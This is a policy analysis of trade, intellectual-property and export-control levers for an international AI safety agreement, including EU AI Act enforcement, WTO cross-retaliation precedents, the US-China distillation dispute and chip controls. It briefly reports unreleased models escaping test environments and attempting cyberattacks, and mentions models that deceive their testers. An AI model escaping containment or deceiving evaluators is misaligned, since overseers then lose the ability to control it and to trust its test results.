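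These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

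Like Catalini and colleagues' entente, the Act sets no conditions on the developer's country, so it does little about a model that a developer keeps for use at home. An American company can sell in Europe if it complies, even though the United States has no comparable law. A company can also decide that Europe isn't worth the trouble. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

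Europe could add a test of the home country's rules, as it has for personal data. Companies can send Europeans' data freely to a country if the European Commission finds its privacy law adequate, a form of jurisdictional certification. Japan adopted extra rules for European data to get such a finding in 2019, and South Korea made its privacy regulator more independent before getting one in 2021. The United States has been less accommodating. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for transfers there in 2015 and 2020, but data kept flowing because companies could use standard contracts instead. An AI condition with a similar alternative would put much less pressure on a government.

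Closing the European market would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, though this measures use, not revenue. China's developers have a very large home market, and they give away many of the models they send abroad. An import condition would therefore influence the United States more than China, but only if European companies could manage without American models while it lasted.

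### Following a car part

The widest import condition would cover any goods made with help from an uncertified model. Suppose Canada bans such goods, and an engineer at a Czech company wants a lighter bracket for a car seat. Her design software comes from an Indian company, which built its AI assistant on an open-weight model from a country outside the agreement. The assistant runs on rented chips in Ireland. It suggests a shape, the engineer changes it, and a factory stamps the bracket out of steel. A German carmaker puts the bracket in a car and ships the car to Canada.

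A Canadian customs officer cannot tell from the steel which AI model the engineer used. The design file would not show it either, since the engineer altered the shape and a certified model might have suggested the same one. The officer would have to rely on paperwork, and to get it the carmaker would have to ask the Czech company, which would have to ask the Indian one. The Indian company might regard its choice of model as a trade secret or have changed models since. If the engineer had used a chatbot on her own phone, none of the companies would know.

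Small error rates would add up across parts. If a car had 1,000 parts designed with AI, and each part's declaration had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one declaration was false.

Customs officials sometimes presume guilt instead of having to prove it. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that anything from the Chinese region of Xinjiang involves forced labor unless the importer shows otherwise. This is burdensome but workable for cotton, which grows in a particular place and leaves a trail of shipments. The AI model behind the bracket reached India as a download, so it left no such trail.

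Software that runs in the finished car is easier to control. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian software in cars' communication and automated driving systems, starting with model year 2027. Manufacturers must keep records and declare that they comply, so officials don't have to identify the software at the border. But the rule generally exempts open-source software. An AI rule with a similar exemption for open-weight models would not cover the assistant behind the bracket or many others like it.

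A workable import condition would probably cover AI services and the models that run inside products, but not products that AI only helped design. It would then put much less trade at risk than a uniform tariff like Nordhaus's.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Some of the governments that control the AI supply chain have started to coordinate, though not for safety reasons. On November 15, 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI.

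The signatories agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure they need to protect, from manufacturing know-how to ports and power grids. They want to prevent theft, hostile control and excessive dependence on any one supplier. They also called for stronger enforcement of national rules protecting sensitive technology, and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security and resilience. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, and it does not make anyone's supply of chips depend on how safely they develop AI.

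Even so, the group could be useful to a safety coalition because it is working on tools that an export condition would need. In August the US State Department invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out risky cargo. It offered up to $50 million, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money. Such a system might detect a cloud company's chips leaving Malaysia, but it would not detect a customer renting them from abroad.

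Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the San Francisco Declaration, so the group lacks the main manufacturer of AI chips and the only seller of the most advanced machines for making them. The European Union had joined the wider initiative in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). *Pax Silica*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says the criteria for joining are unclear and the commitments vague. Members can't count on favorable treatment. The day after Singapore signed, the United States put it on the list of five countries whose chip purchases need new licenses.

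Adding a safety condition would also reverse a policy that many participants have endorsed. In June nearly three dozen countries signed another Pax Silica declaration, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Japan and the United Kingdom might be the natural members to propose such a condition, because they signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Declaration. They would have to persuade the United States, which controls most of the chips.

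## Could intellectual property rights be withdrawn as a penalty?

A coalition that makes no chips and buys few AI services could still stop enforcing the patents and copyrights of companies from a country it wants to punish. The WTO has authorized governments to do this in three trade disputes, but none of those governments did so. The penalty would hurt AI developers less than film studios or drug companies, because AI developers protect their models mainly by keeping them secret.

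### Why a small country would rather copy than tax

When the WTO allows a country to retaliate, the country must not do more harm than it has suffered in lost trade. It must normally retaliate in the same field of trade, and can turn to another field, such as intellectual property, only if retaliating in the same field would be impractical or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough.

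Suppose an island of 100,000 people doubles the price of American flour with a tariff. The islanders pay more for bread, while American millers lose a tiny fraction of their sales. If the island instead lets a local company stream American films without paying the studios, the islanders get cheaper films and the studios lose the fees. Tariffs can push import prices higher than a small country's people will accept (IP-Watch, 2008). By Barrett's reasoning, ignoring copyright is also a more believable threat because the country gains from carrying it out.

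Copying has drawbacks as a penalty, though. The copies would remain illegal in other countries, so the streaming company couldn't sell them abroad. Officials would have to put a value on each copied film to stay within the WTO's limit. A drug company might not build a factory to copy a patented medicine if it had to stop as soon as the other country complied.

### Ecuador, Antigua and Brazil

Ecuador won a case against the European Union's rules on banana imports. It asked to retaliate against $450 million of trade, according to the WTO's *EC – Bananas III* (2000), and arbitrators allowed $201.6 million a year. If tariffs could not reach that sum, Ecuador could suspend protection for sound recordings, industrial designs and regional product names. It never did, and in April 2001 it reached an agreement with the EU on new import rules. The United States had already put tariffs on $191 million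 of European goods over the same rules, so Ecuador's threat was probably not the main reason the EU agreed. The dispute continued until 2012.

Antigua and Barbuda complained that the United States had broken its promise to open its gambling market by prosecuting foreign gambling websites. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, reports that the WTO ruled for Antigua and let it suspend American companies' intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion. Infojustice, a website on intellectual property policy, reports that when the WTO gave final approval in January 2013, Antigua's lawyer said he had heard more from American negotiators in two weeks than in the previous ten years.

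Those conversations achieved little. The United States offered about $2 million in November 2016, and Antigua refused. By September 2017, Antigua put its losses at more than $200 million, roughly ten times the authorized annual amount. At that point it was still only considering suspending copyrights (IP-Watch, 2017). The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists it as pending.

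Brazil did better in its case against American cotton subsidies, which it won. It asked to retaliate by $2.68 billion a year. In August 2009 arbitrators approved an amount that would vary with US spending, and estimated it at $294.7 million on 2006 figures (IISD's *WTO gives Brazil the green light to retaliate against U.S. cotton subsidies*). Brazil could suspend intellectual property rights only if the amount rose above a threshold, initially $409.7 million. The trade lawyer Brendan McGivern (2009) pointed out that this gave the United States partial control over whether Brazil could do so, because the amount depended on how many export credit guarantees the United States had issued the year before.

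The sum for 2009 was $829 million, well above the threshold. In March 2010 Brazil announced tariffs on $591 million of American goods and proposed to make up the rest by suspending patents and copyrights, including those on medicines and films. The United States agreed to a deal in April, shortly before the tariffs were due to start. It changed its export credits and paid $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, but left most of its cotton subsidies in place. It paid another $300 million in 2014 to end the case.

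Brazil's threat was the largest of the three and the only one that led the other side to pay. However, its tariffs were closer to taking effect than its measures against patents and copyrights, so it is hard to say how much those measures added to the threat. Governments may have held back for political reasons. Frederick Abbott, a law professor, said in 2008 that the biggest obstacles to cross-retaliation "are not legal issues" (IP-Watch's *WTO Cross-Retaliation Could Bring Compliance But Political Pressure High*). A small country that depends on American tourists, investment and aid has good reason to avoid a conflict over pirated films.

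Russia withdrew patent protection in 2022 without asking the WTO. Its government can let companies use inventions without the owners' consent, and it set the compensation for owners from "unfriendly" countries at zero. Those countries did not lift their sanctions.

The WTO authorizes cross-retaliation only against members that break its agreements. Breaking an AI safety treaty, or staying out of one, would not violate those agreements, so a coalition would need another legal ground.

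### What an AI developer has to lose

If a coalition stopped protecting the intellectual property of developers in a country that ignores its safety rules, it might begin with trade secrets, which are a developer's most valuable property. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) and training methods easily qualify, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026).

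The coalition could tell its courts to reject the developer's trade secret claims, but this would matter only if an employee left with the weights or a hacker stole them. Otherwise, the weights would remain on the developer's servers, where others could not copy them. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) notes that a developer may lose practical control of a leaked model even with the law on its side. Rejecting the claims would also reward theft, which could undermine safety because the thieves might remove the model's safeguards.

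Trade secret law would matter more if an AI safety agreement were working well. Inspectors might need to see how a company had trained a model, and the company would want a legal guarantee that the inspectors would not pass the details to a competitor. Safety disclosures may conflict with trade secret protection, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq. A coalition could offer strong protection for disclosed secrets as a benefit of membership, but withdrawing that protection as a penalty would make companies in other countries less willing to share information with inspectors.

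Developers also rely on contracts. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build rival frontier models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. A government could refuse to enforce these terms, which would let local companies distill American models without fear of being sued at home. But developers could still close those companies' accounts, which is quicker than suing. China could hardly use a refusal to enforce the terms as a threat, because American developers already complain that Chinese companies ignore them.

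Copyright covers the code that developers write to train and run their models. Much of that code never leaves the company, so outsiders could not copy it even if they were free to.

It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. American law requires a human author, and a largely automated process produces the weights, so *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) considers claims to own them weak. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) calls it an open question whether choosing the data and algorithms is enough to make someone the author. A coalition might therefore be withdrawing a right that its courts would never have recognized. Even if copyright does cover weights, developers of open-weight models would lose little, because they have already given their models away. Some of their licenses require credit or payment from large companies,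 which could then ignore those conditions.

Patents look more promising because they are public, so others could use an invention as soon as a government stopped protecting it. But AI developers seldom enforce patents against each other. Google patented a form of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and its rivals have built their businesses on transformers. In chipmaking, the main obstacle is technical rather than legal. If China canceled ASML's Chinese patents, Chinese engineers would still have to work out how to build the company's machines.

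A coalition could do more damage by withdrawing rights from industries that have to publish what they sell, as Brazil planned to do. The United States earns more than $100 billion a year from foreign users of its intellectual property, though some of this is payments between branches of the same company. China earns roughly a tenth as much. The threat would therefore worry the United States more than China, and much of the cost would fall on studios and drug companies that have never trained a frontier model.

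### Keeping out products made with stolen secrets

A government can also enforce its own companies' rights more aggressively. Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, ban imports that infringe American patents or were made with stolen trade secrets. A company complaining about trade secrets must also show that the imports injure an American industry or threaten to, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Section 337 Intellectual Property Litigation* explains. In 2014, the ITC banned imports of certain rubber resins for ten years in a case against the Chinese company Sino Legend.

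Such cases are uncommon. Sterne Kessler's *ITC Section 337 Year in Review* (2026) reports 39 investigations opened in 2025 that involved patents on how products work, and only two that involved trade secrets. Section 337 is also difficult to apply to AI because it covers "articles", which do not include digital data sent electronically, according to a guide by the law firm Klarquist. The ITC could perhaps ban a robot that contained a copied model, but it could not ban a download of the same model or a chatbot subscription.

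The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreign people and companies responsible for significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten the country's security or economy. The sanctions can apply even if nothing crosses the border, and they can include freezing assets and cutting off exports to those sanctioned.

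Distillation probably does not count as trade secret theft. Distillers use answers that any customer could get, without breaking into a developer's servers, and it is generally legal to buy a product and study how it works. Tishler thinks a court might still object to the scale of the collection. She cites a case in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public.

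In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that the ruling does not extend to distillation because it concerned a private database and alleged copying of code. The comparison does seem weak, because someone who collects enough quotes can reconstruct the database, but collecting a model's answers never yields its weights. Sokhansanj thinks there is a better case under computer fraud law against distillers who use false accounts to get around a ban. No court had decided the trade secret question when Tishler wrote in May 2026.

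### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published an advisory accusing the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

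China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, that distillation is a common practice, and that some American companies distill Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry had a point about common practice, since Elon Musk had testified earlier in the year that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. But the ministry's reply did not mention the fraudulent accounts.

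The American agencies may have exaggerated how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Helen Toner (2026), a researcher on AI policy, told a Senate committee in April that the evidence of distillation was strong but that distillation was far from the only factor in the competition. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, one of China's most powerful developers, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

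The US government has so far done little to punish the companies. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi, the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek over its alleged help to China's military, to avoid raising tensions (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*). By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese company on its export blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April, would create a public list of offenders and let the president freeze their assets. In mid-November its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it.

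The developers' own defenses seem to have achieved more. In October Anthropic stopped customers from altering the record of a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that Z.AI has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation are improving (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The same person said that November's limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rest of the dispute, in which American developers have protected their models by controlling access while the legal arguments remain unsettled.

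None of these measures requires Chinese developers to meet a safety standard. A developer could satisfy every American demand by closing its fraudulent accounts, and then train an equally dangerous model without them. Another could test its models carefully and still face sanctions for distilling. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation can remove guardrails, but the ones he mentioned keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that stopping distillation would give the United States time to develop its models safely, but slowing China down for that reason still sets no safety standard for China to meet.

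The proposed act could link asset freezes to AI safety, because it would let the president decide whether to impose them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that this discretion would leave room to bargain. The president could offer not to freeze the assets of developers that accepted safety tests, but American companies would object if those developers kept distilling.

### Licensing as a reward

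A coalition could instead use intellectual property to attract members, by licensing them technology that outsiders cannot get. Safety techniques would be a poor choice for this. If members withheld a better way to detect models that deceive their testers, for example, outsiders' models would be more dangerous to everyone, including the members. The Montreal Protocol exempts equipment for recycling ozone-depleting substances from its limits on exporting technology to non-parties for a similar reason.

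Capable models would be more tempting, but sharing them could spread the abilities that the agreement was meant to contain. Nuclear technology has already raised this problem. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used the reactor to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that had received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, but Nicholas Miller's 2017 study found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons.

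Members could reduce the risk by keeping the models on their own servers and licensing only access to them. They could then refuse dangerous requests and cut off a country that left the agreement. But customers might still distill the models, and today's best public models are only a few months ahead of the free ones, so access to them is a limited incentive. Access to the stronger models that companies have not released would be a better incentive, but sharing them would also be riskier for members.

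Licenses for narrower systems, such as models that forecast storms or read medical scans, would carry less risk. The coalition would have to pay the companies that own these systems, much as the Multilateral Fund paid to convert refrigerator factories. The licenses might attract countries with no frontier developers, but they would do little to attract the United States or China, which can build such systems themselves.

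## Would China or the United States give way or retaliate?

An AI safety agreement most needs China and the United States, which are also the two countries best able to retaliate. In October 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib nevertheless argued for threatening China in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Leaders of several AI companies had by then called for slower development, and unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any slowdown that would leave it "permanently in second place". They therefore think the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries.

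The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which the United States would ease trade restrictions once both sides had agreed to slow down. The obvious targets are AI chips and rented computing power, though a threat of tariffs would work the same way. The threat is meant to lead to cooperation, which Goldstein and Salib already favored. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they had urged the two countries to back a single lab.

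The plan makes sense only if the United States won't slow down alone. Throttling would also have to hurt China more than a slowdown would, and China would have to be unable to retaliate painfully enough to make the United States back down first. China would also have to believe that agreeing to slow down would end the throttling.

### Would China accept second place?

China's record on nuclear weapons supports Goldstein and Salib's expectation. For years it refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear weapons because its arsenal was much smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the Chinese government is unlikely to accept limits on its AI development. China has also been catching up, which makes this a bad time to ask it to stop. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that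 in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

Governments have sometimes temporarily accepted stricter limits than their rivals. In 1922 Japan signed a treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An AI agreement that China signed on similarly unequal terms might not last either.

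How each country responds depends largely on what the deal limits. If both stop work for a year, the one that is ahead stays ahead, whereas an equal ceiling on how capable their models can be would let the one behind catch up to the ceiling. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an equal ceiling far more likely than a deal that leaves China behind. China would probably need less persuading to accept an equal ceiling, but the United States would have to give up its lead and might become the harder side to convince.

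### Would throttling hurt enough?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, explains why Anthropic and others want strict controls on chips. If AI that builds its own successors is as powerful and dangerous as they expect, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Vagle (2026) disagrees in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, arguing that people who fear China will win the race misjudge its capabilities. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without a deal and would have less need to threaten anyone.

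Rhodium Group estimated that if the United States stopped smuggling, limited remote access and withdrew its licenses for H200 sales, its computing power in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China struggled to expand its own chip production, but only five if it did well. In a looser scenario, where the United States lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies, the 2030 ratio would be five if China struggled and three if it did well.

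Suppose American computing power in 2030 is the same in both scenarios. Strict controls would then reduce China's computing power by about 70 percent if its chipmakers did badly, and 40 percent if they did well. These are large losses, but China could still use its remaining computing power however it liked, whereas a deal would limit what it could build. A government that trusted its own chipmakers might prefer the controls to a deal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese developers have already adapted to scarce chips by making their models more efficient.

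### Would China believe that the throttling would end?

A threat of this kind works only if the United States is willing to trade its controls away, and many supporters of the controls are not willing to do so. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that strong controls on chips "should not be up for negotiation", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). From that point of view, China would still be a rival even if it agreed to slow down, and the United States would still have reason to keep chips from it.

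The Trump administration has been willing to bargain over chip export controls, but not for AI safety. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the administration decided to allow sales of powerful chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". If China can get chips in exchange for money or soybean purchases, it has little reason to accept an AI slowdown to get them.

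### The trade conflict of 2025 and 2026

China's response to American tariffs gives some idea of how it would respond to throttling. In February 2025 President Trump put a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, saying that China had failed to stop exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, an opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. He doubled it in March. In April he announced much larger tariffs on most countries, and China matched the new tariff on its goods. After the two countries had raised tariffs on each other for about a week, the American rate on Chinese goods was 145 percent and the Chinese rate on American goods was 125 percent.

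China did more damage with rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. It refined 91 percent of the world's supply in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). On April 4, 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven of the metals, and it issued the licenses slowly. In May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a car factory in Chicago for a week.

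That month negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut both countries' tariffs by 115 percentage points. The United States then accused China of still holding back licenses, and restricted exports of chip design software and some aircraft parts. RANE (2025), a risk consultancy, reported that China linked its rare-earth controls to American restrictions, including those on Nvidia's H20 chip, and insisted that the United States remove the software controls. By July the United States had lifted the software controls and said it would allow H20 sales.

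The conflict escalated again on September 29, when the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and said that companies in any country would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. CFR's *China, United States and AI Race* called China's new approach a "big square, great wall" policy, a play on the American phrase "small yard, high fence". Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but he and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30.

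| Talks | What the United States gave up | What China gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut its tariffs from 145 to 30 percent | Cut its tariffs from 125 to 10 percent and promised to lift other countermeasures |
| London and after, June–July 2025 | Lifted limits on chip design software and aircraft parts; agreed to H20 sales | Promised to approve rare-earth licenses faster |
| Busan, October 2025 | Halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent; suspended the blacklist extension and port fees | Suspended October's rare-earth rules and its own port fees; promised to buy soybeans and control fentanyl chemicals |

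Neither country gave up anything it considered vital. China kept its industrial policy, and the United States kept its main controls on advanced chips until December. But the United States began to trade away technology controls it had earlier presented as matters of national security. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributed this to fear of disrupted trade. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the truce helps China catch up more than it helps the United States, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

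The fentanyl tariff is the part of the conflict that most resembles linkage for AI safety. The United States taxed ordinary goods to change how China regulated a dangerous product. China retaliated at first, then promised stricter regulation in return for the United States halving the tariff, and in November 2025 it restricted exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to North America. This was a small concession for China. Licensing large data centers might be a similar one, but giving up frontier AI would be far larger.

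In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the emergency law Trump used for the fentanyl tariff and most of his other new tariffs on China does not authorize tariffs. The ruling took away a president's quickest way to threaten a country's trade. Other laws allow tariffs only for a limited time or after an investigation, so a tariff over AI safety would take longer to impose. If Congress had approved it, though, China would have less reason to hope that a court would cancel it.

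In November, China extended its side of the truce until January 10, 2027. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report, China kept a 10 percent tariff on American goods and continued to suspend another 24 percent, along with measures against more than two dozen American companies. China said it might adjust its tariffs if the United States replaced those the courts had struck down. Its controls on the original seven rare earths remain in force. The November 19 summit in Shenzhen produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

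Three days before that summit, the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. The Chinese foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be. China may have been avoiding a commitment until the truce expired, when it could again restrict rare earths.

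### Europe's retreat over airline emissions

The closest precedent for retaliation against a regulatory condition comes from aviation. In January 2012 the EU began requiring airlines to hold permits for the carbon dioxide from every flight into or out of its airports. A flight from Beijing to Frankfurt counted in full, including the part over China. Airlines got most of the permits free. The EU also offered to exempt incoming flights from any country that adopted equivalent measures, much as an AI coalition might exempt a country that regulated its own developers.

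China forbade its airlines to take part without government approval. In March 2012 Airbus said China was holding up orders for 45 of its planes, worth about $12 billion. Chinese airlines had estimated the first-year cost of the EU's rule at about $125 million, roughly a hundredth of that. Airbus had not helped make the rule, but it joined several European airlines in asking their governments to stop it. India and Russia also objected, and Congress was preparing a law that would let the US government forbid American airlines to comply.

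That November the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for a year for flights to and from countries outside Europe, saying it wanted to give ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, time to agree on a global system. In 2016 ICAO adopted one under which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere, and European pressure probably helped bring it about. But the system is weaker than the EU's rule, and the EU has repeatedly extended the suspension.

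The EU's highest court had upheld the rule in December 2011, but the EU still retreated because its own exporters had more to lose than the airlines it was regulating. Similarly, a European ban on Chinese chatbots might cost Chinese developers little, and China could retaliate by making it harder to sell German cars there.

Retaliation does not always succeed. In 2024 the EU put extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars, although Germany voted against them. China responded with duties on European brandy, pork and dairy products, but the EU kept its tariffs. The tariffs protected European carmakers, so they had supporters in industry as well as opponents. An AI coalition might likewise resist retaliation better if its own developers benefited from its import conditions, though outsiders could then more easily dismiss the conditions as protectionism.

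### American threats over digital rules

The United States has used trade threats to make other countries regulate technology companies less. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The chip threat also set a condition on exports, but countries would have met it by regulating less.

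The EU has yielded less to American pressure. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms. The US Trade Representative responded by threatening fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among others. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The EU kept its digital laws. Its proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act may be partly a response to American pressure, but European companies had also asked for a delay.

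If the EU refused to admit American AI services because the United States lacked a safety law, it could expect a stronger reaction than if it fined a single company, because the refusal would affect every American developer.

### Could a coalition pressure the United States?

The behavior of Europe, Japan and other American allies in 2025 suggests that they would hesitate to impose trade penalties on the United States if it stayed out of an AI agreement they had joined. Most countries did not retaliate against Trump's tariffs. The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them and accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. Many EU members also depend on the United States for their defense, and several feared that it would stop helping Ukraine.

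In the ten-country example, a trade ban that would cost each member 0.5 if it failed is worth trying if its chance of success is better than one in three. If the outsider's retaliation costs each member another 0.5, the chance has to be better than one in two.

The allies have had more success resisting American threats. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. European leaders discussed bringing back the €93 billion package and using a law that lets the EU restrict services and intellectual property in response to economic coercion. American share prices fell sharply, and Trump dropped the tariffs within days, citing a framework for a deal over Greenland. It is hard to tell how much the European threat contributed, and persuading a president to drop a new tariff is easier than persuading the United States to limit an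 industry it considers vital.

China has shown that it can change American policy by withholding something American factories need. A coalition that included China might therefore frighten Washington, but Japan and Europe would be reluctant to side with China against their main ally. Many Americans would also see the safety agreement as a Chinese project.

Foreign pressure would probably work best by strengthening the many Americans who already want an agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Paris Declaration, and all three sell heavily abroad. A European import condition might achieve more than a tariff on bourbon if it gave these companies a reason to lobby for a federal safety law, as foreign markets gave South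 Korean exporters a reason to favor the Montreal Protocol. But developers could also lobby Washington to retaliate, which would cost them less than accepting limits on their best models.

### What a threat can set off

Threatening a country's supplies gives it a reason to find other sources. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China stopped most rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japan then invested in an Australian mining company and cut China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. China's 2025 export controls had a similar effect on the United States. That July, the Defense Department became the largest shareholder in the country's main rare-earth miner. Each threat therefore tends to weaken the next one, although Japan took more than a decade to make this progress and China could still hurt Japan.

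Nvidia's former head, Jensen Huang, made the same argument about chips, saying that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own. This is partly true, but China had set out to build its own chip industry years before the United States restricted AI chips. The drawback of a new threat depends on how much sooner China would succeed because of it. If an AI agreement is likely to matter most within the next few years, a threat that works for only five years might still be worth making.

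Pressure could also close the channels that governments need to discuss safety. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Thorbecke notes that official talks between the two countries on AI safety also stopped for about two years before 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, therefore want to keep export controls out of the AI talks and limit the talks to exchanges of technical practice. They think the talks should cover dangers that both countries recognize, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems.

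The November 2026 summit is some evidence that talks can continue under pressure. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the leaders found common ground on that subject even as Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies. But neither country gives up much by keeping humans involved in military decisions. Talks about inspecting data centers would require far more trust, and China could suspend those talks more easily than it could replace American chips.

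A threat could also make the safety rules look like a weapon. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", or controlling AI by restricting computing hardware. Most proposed safety agreements are based on the same idea. A Chinese official who has spent four years dealing with chip controls might see a treaty limit on computing power as an extension of them.

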